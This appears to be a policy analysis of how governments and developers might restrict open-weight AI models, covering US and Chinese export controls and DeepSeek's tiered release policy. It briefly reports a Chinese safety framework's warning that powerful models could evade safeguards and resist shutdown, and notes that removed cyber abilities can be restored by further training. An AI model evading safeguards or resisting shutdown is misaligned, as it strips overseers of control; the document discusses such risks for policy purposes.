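Tech Policy Press argues that the industry's campaign against restrictions on open models went too far. It agrees that banning open models, foreign or domestic, would be a terrible idea, but it doesn't think they should be exempt from requirements to reduce risk, because the ordinary use of open models, like that of closed ones, has foreseeable dangers. It wants the law to require developers to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

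Compulsory checks would require legislation, and a compulsory review before publication could face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections in case they do. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require the government's permission to publish. A scheme would probably be easier to defend in court if it set a short deadline for the review, limited the grounds for refusal and allowed a quick appeal, although a short deadline would also limit what the testers could find.

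### Export controls before and after publication

Export law already gives governments some power to stop the spread of a technology without banning it at home. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if they are applied only at the right chokepoints.

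A government can restrict access to a model while the developer hosts it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order was an unpublished letter and that access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. If Anthropic had published the weights before the order, the letter would have had no effect on copies people had already downloaded.

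Until an open-weight model is published, one company holds its files. A government could require the company to get a licence before uploading them to a public site, and grant it only after an outside test. The government would need clear legal authority, and Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government currently has no legal tool for controlling weights. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it.

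Even that rule would not have applied to models with published weights. The exemption makes sense for protecting secrets, because published weights are no longer secret. But it is close to the opposite of what a regulator would want for reducing misuse, since publishing the weights frees them from control.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still restrict the chips the developer needs for its next model, or the cloud companies that offer the current one. Advanced chips are scarce in China, as Moonshot reportedly found when training Kimi K3, so their supply could give a government leverage to verify training compute. If it licensed sales of these chips, it could require buyers to keep checkpoints and report their training compute. But this could not undo an earlier release. It would also work only while developers needed those chips, and Cheung and Wang describe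 how Chinese chipmakers are using open weights to optimise their own products for Chinese models.

### Tiered rules in China

The Chinese government is in the best position to compel China's open-weight developers. Cheung and Wang give two reasons why it has so far encouraged open release. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones (DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put it at 5 per cent), and publishing the weights lets developers around the world help improve the models. The government, banks and armed forces can also run a model offline if they have its weights, so no foreign company can cut them off.

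Chinese legal scholars have nevertheless proposed limits. At a roundtable convened by the intellectual property division of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file a notice. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Core technology that affects national security would stay closed or be shared only within a strictly controlled group. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons.

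By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to the public, and the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In September, a Chinese standards committee warned in the third version of its AI safety framework that the most powerful models could evade safeguards and resist being shut down, according to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

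On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. A law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

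- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as proposed.

The three conditions would cover different models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October. Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. The compute condition alone would have covered none of them, but four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters.

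A threshold based on total parameters is easier to check than a compute threshold because anyone with the files can count the parameters exactly. It also covers large mixture-of-experts models that stay below a compute threshold. But ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory chooses the number of parameters and could design a model to fall just under the limit.

The ranking condition is much harder to predict. The draft doesn't say which organisation would do the ranking, and it allows for measures such as performance, safety, training efficiency and worldwide use. A fairly weak model could therefore be covered because many people use it. A developer also can't know before training ends whether its model will be in the top ten, which would make it difficult to book an audit in advance.

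The controls would be much lighter for open-weight models than for closed ones. Technology that is already public through open-source release would be exempt, and the ministry has proposed automatic licences for exports that involve open-source technology. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who examines these licences in the newsletter issue *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks the priority is to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them. No procedure yet exists for granting automatic licences for technology, but those for imported goods usually take ten working days, half the 20 that are considered appropriate for most outside evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

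The draft could still give Beijing new leverage over developers. Colville argues that the ministries could later use the licences to delay, block or channel the best Chinese open releases. They could also make a safety test a condition of the licence. The Commerce Ministry has partly justified the controls on safety grounds. According to The Straits Times, a spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control.

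ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. If a safety check led developers to cut their own testing short so they could publish before it applied, it would be worse than no check.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies in advance. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts licensing model weights for use abroad as one of these transfers. It is less certain whether the requirement covers putting weights on a public website under a free licence. Akin says it remains unsettled which activities companies must register. ChinaTalk observes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.

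Even a strict Chinese licence would not give the European Commission the information it needs, because the ministry would receive that information and has no duty to pass it on. The ministry also has different aims, since the draft protects Chinese intellectual property as well as security. European regulators would need an agreement to share test results, or would have to repeat the tests themselves.

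### DeepSeek's rules for its own releases

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it may decline to release a model's weights. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) gives the policy's title as *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The policy uses no compute threshold. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.

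DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with existing ones, area by area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describe three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight models | a pass in the applicable safety assessment |
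| L2 | equal to or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access | further analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | equal to or above those leading models | the committee's approval and an internal written record of a sufficient safety margin |

The safety margin is the gap between the risk that remains after precautions and DeepSeek's "red lines", the limits it has set on acceptable risk. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

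When DeepSeek is considering publishing a model, it tests the model with the hosted service's safeguards switched off. It also approves hosting and publication separately, so permission to offer a model on its website does not include permission to publish the files (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). A model could therefore be available to paying customers for months, or permanently, without becoming open-weight.

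DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute was probably below the European threshold. At its release, though, it was among the best open-weight models at cyber tasks, though still behind the leading closed ones. It would probably have been at L2 for cyberattacks, so its weights would have needed the committee's approval. On this point DeepSeek's own rule is better targeted than the European law, because it depends on a model's abilities and so also covers capable models trained with little compute.

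Testing each area separately also reveals strengths that an overall ranking can hide. A model that trails the leaders on average but matches them at hacking would be at L3 for cyberattacks. However, a realistic test would include further training, like OpenAI's with gpt-oss, as well as switching off the service's filters.

A model's level can fall when somebody releases a better model. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that equals the best closed model at hacking, which puts it at L3. If a closed competitor releases a better model three months later, DeepSeek's model falls to L2 and apparently no longer needs the documented safety margin. If another company then publishes a stronger open-weight model, DeepSeek's falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. Yet DeepSeek's model is no less useful to an attacker than it was at L3.

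This standard is purely relative, so it allows a series of releases to raise the danger gradually. Fixed red lines would prevent that if DeepSeek applied them at every level. According to the Bulgarian report, DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on the judgement of frontier safety experts and on an emerging international discussion. Without figures, two honest reviewers could disagree about how close a model was to a red line.

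### The company as its own auditor

The larger weakness is that DeepSeek decides whether its own model passes. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, legal, product and operations. According to Yicai Global, the committee may invite outside experts when necessary but doesn't have to. The written record of the safety margin is also internal.

DeepSeek's own staff know the model better than any outsider, and they can test it at every stage of training without risking a leak. But the company owes much of its popularity to open weights. AiF reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company would release even its most powerful models with open weights. A staff committee that withheld one would be going against his promise.

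Outsiders can learn little from a developer's internal process, as DeepSeek's past testing shows. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had tested its models for frontier risks but that Chinese companies did not publish such results. Three months later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek V3.2, though it acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run some without reporting them. Outsiders know from the new policy what procedure to expect, but they still can't tell whether the committee followed it or how strong its evidence was.

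Once DeepSeek publishes a model, outside testers can repeat the comparison and may find that the company classified it at too low a level, but by then it is too late to stop the release. If DeepSeek withholds a model, outsiders can't examine the decision. DeepSeek would help with both problems by publishing the reference models, tests and scores behind each classification, though it might have to keep the most hazardous questions private.

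DeepSeek's policy could be more useful to a regulator than intended, because its L3 classification resembles the "high-impact capabilities" in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An internal record that put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP at L3 would be good evidence for designating it, and the Commission could ask for the record under Article 91. The record would not settle the model's legal status, because L3 can apply to a single risk area and the Act's test is more general. A company that expects such a request also has a reason to classify its models too low or write vague records.

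### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

According to the Bulgarian report, DeepSeek's domestic rivals Alibaba and Tencent have taken a different precaution by releasing advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Unlike filters on a hosted service, a change to the model itself remains when someone downloads the weights. But someone with enough skill might restore the removed abilities through further training, which was all Z.ai used to make GLM-5.3 much better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2.

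Alibaba also keeps some models closed, but partly for commercial reasons. Cheung and Wang describe a disagreement at the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish the weights in full and managers who cared more about income from hosted access. A closed release gives a regulator more time to test the model, even if nobody intended it as a safety measure.

Moonshot gave outsiders a bigger role in the release of Kimi K3. The British and American institutes published their tests of the model's abilities four days before Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July. The institutes had no power to delay the release, but DeepSeek's policy does not require even a public report from outsiders before the weights are available.

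Chinese developers still rarely publish safety results. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31. Many of the others may have been too small to need much testing. For any model with public weights, a laboratory can at least check Alibaba's and Tencent's claims by training a copy on cyber tasks and measuring how much data and compute it takes to restore the missing ability.
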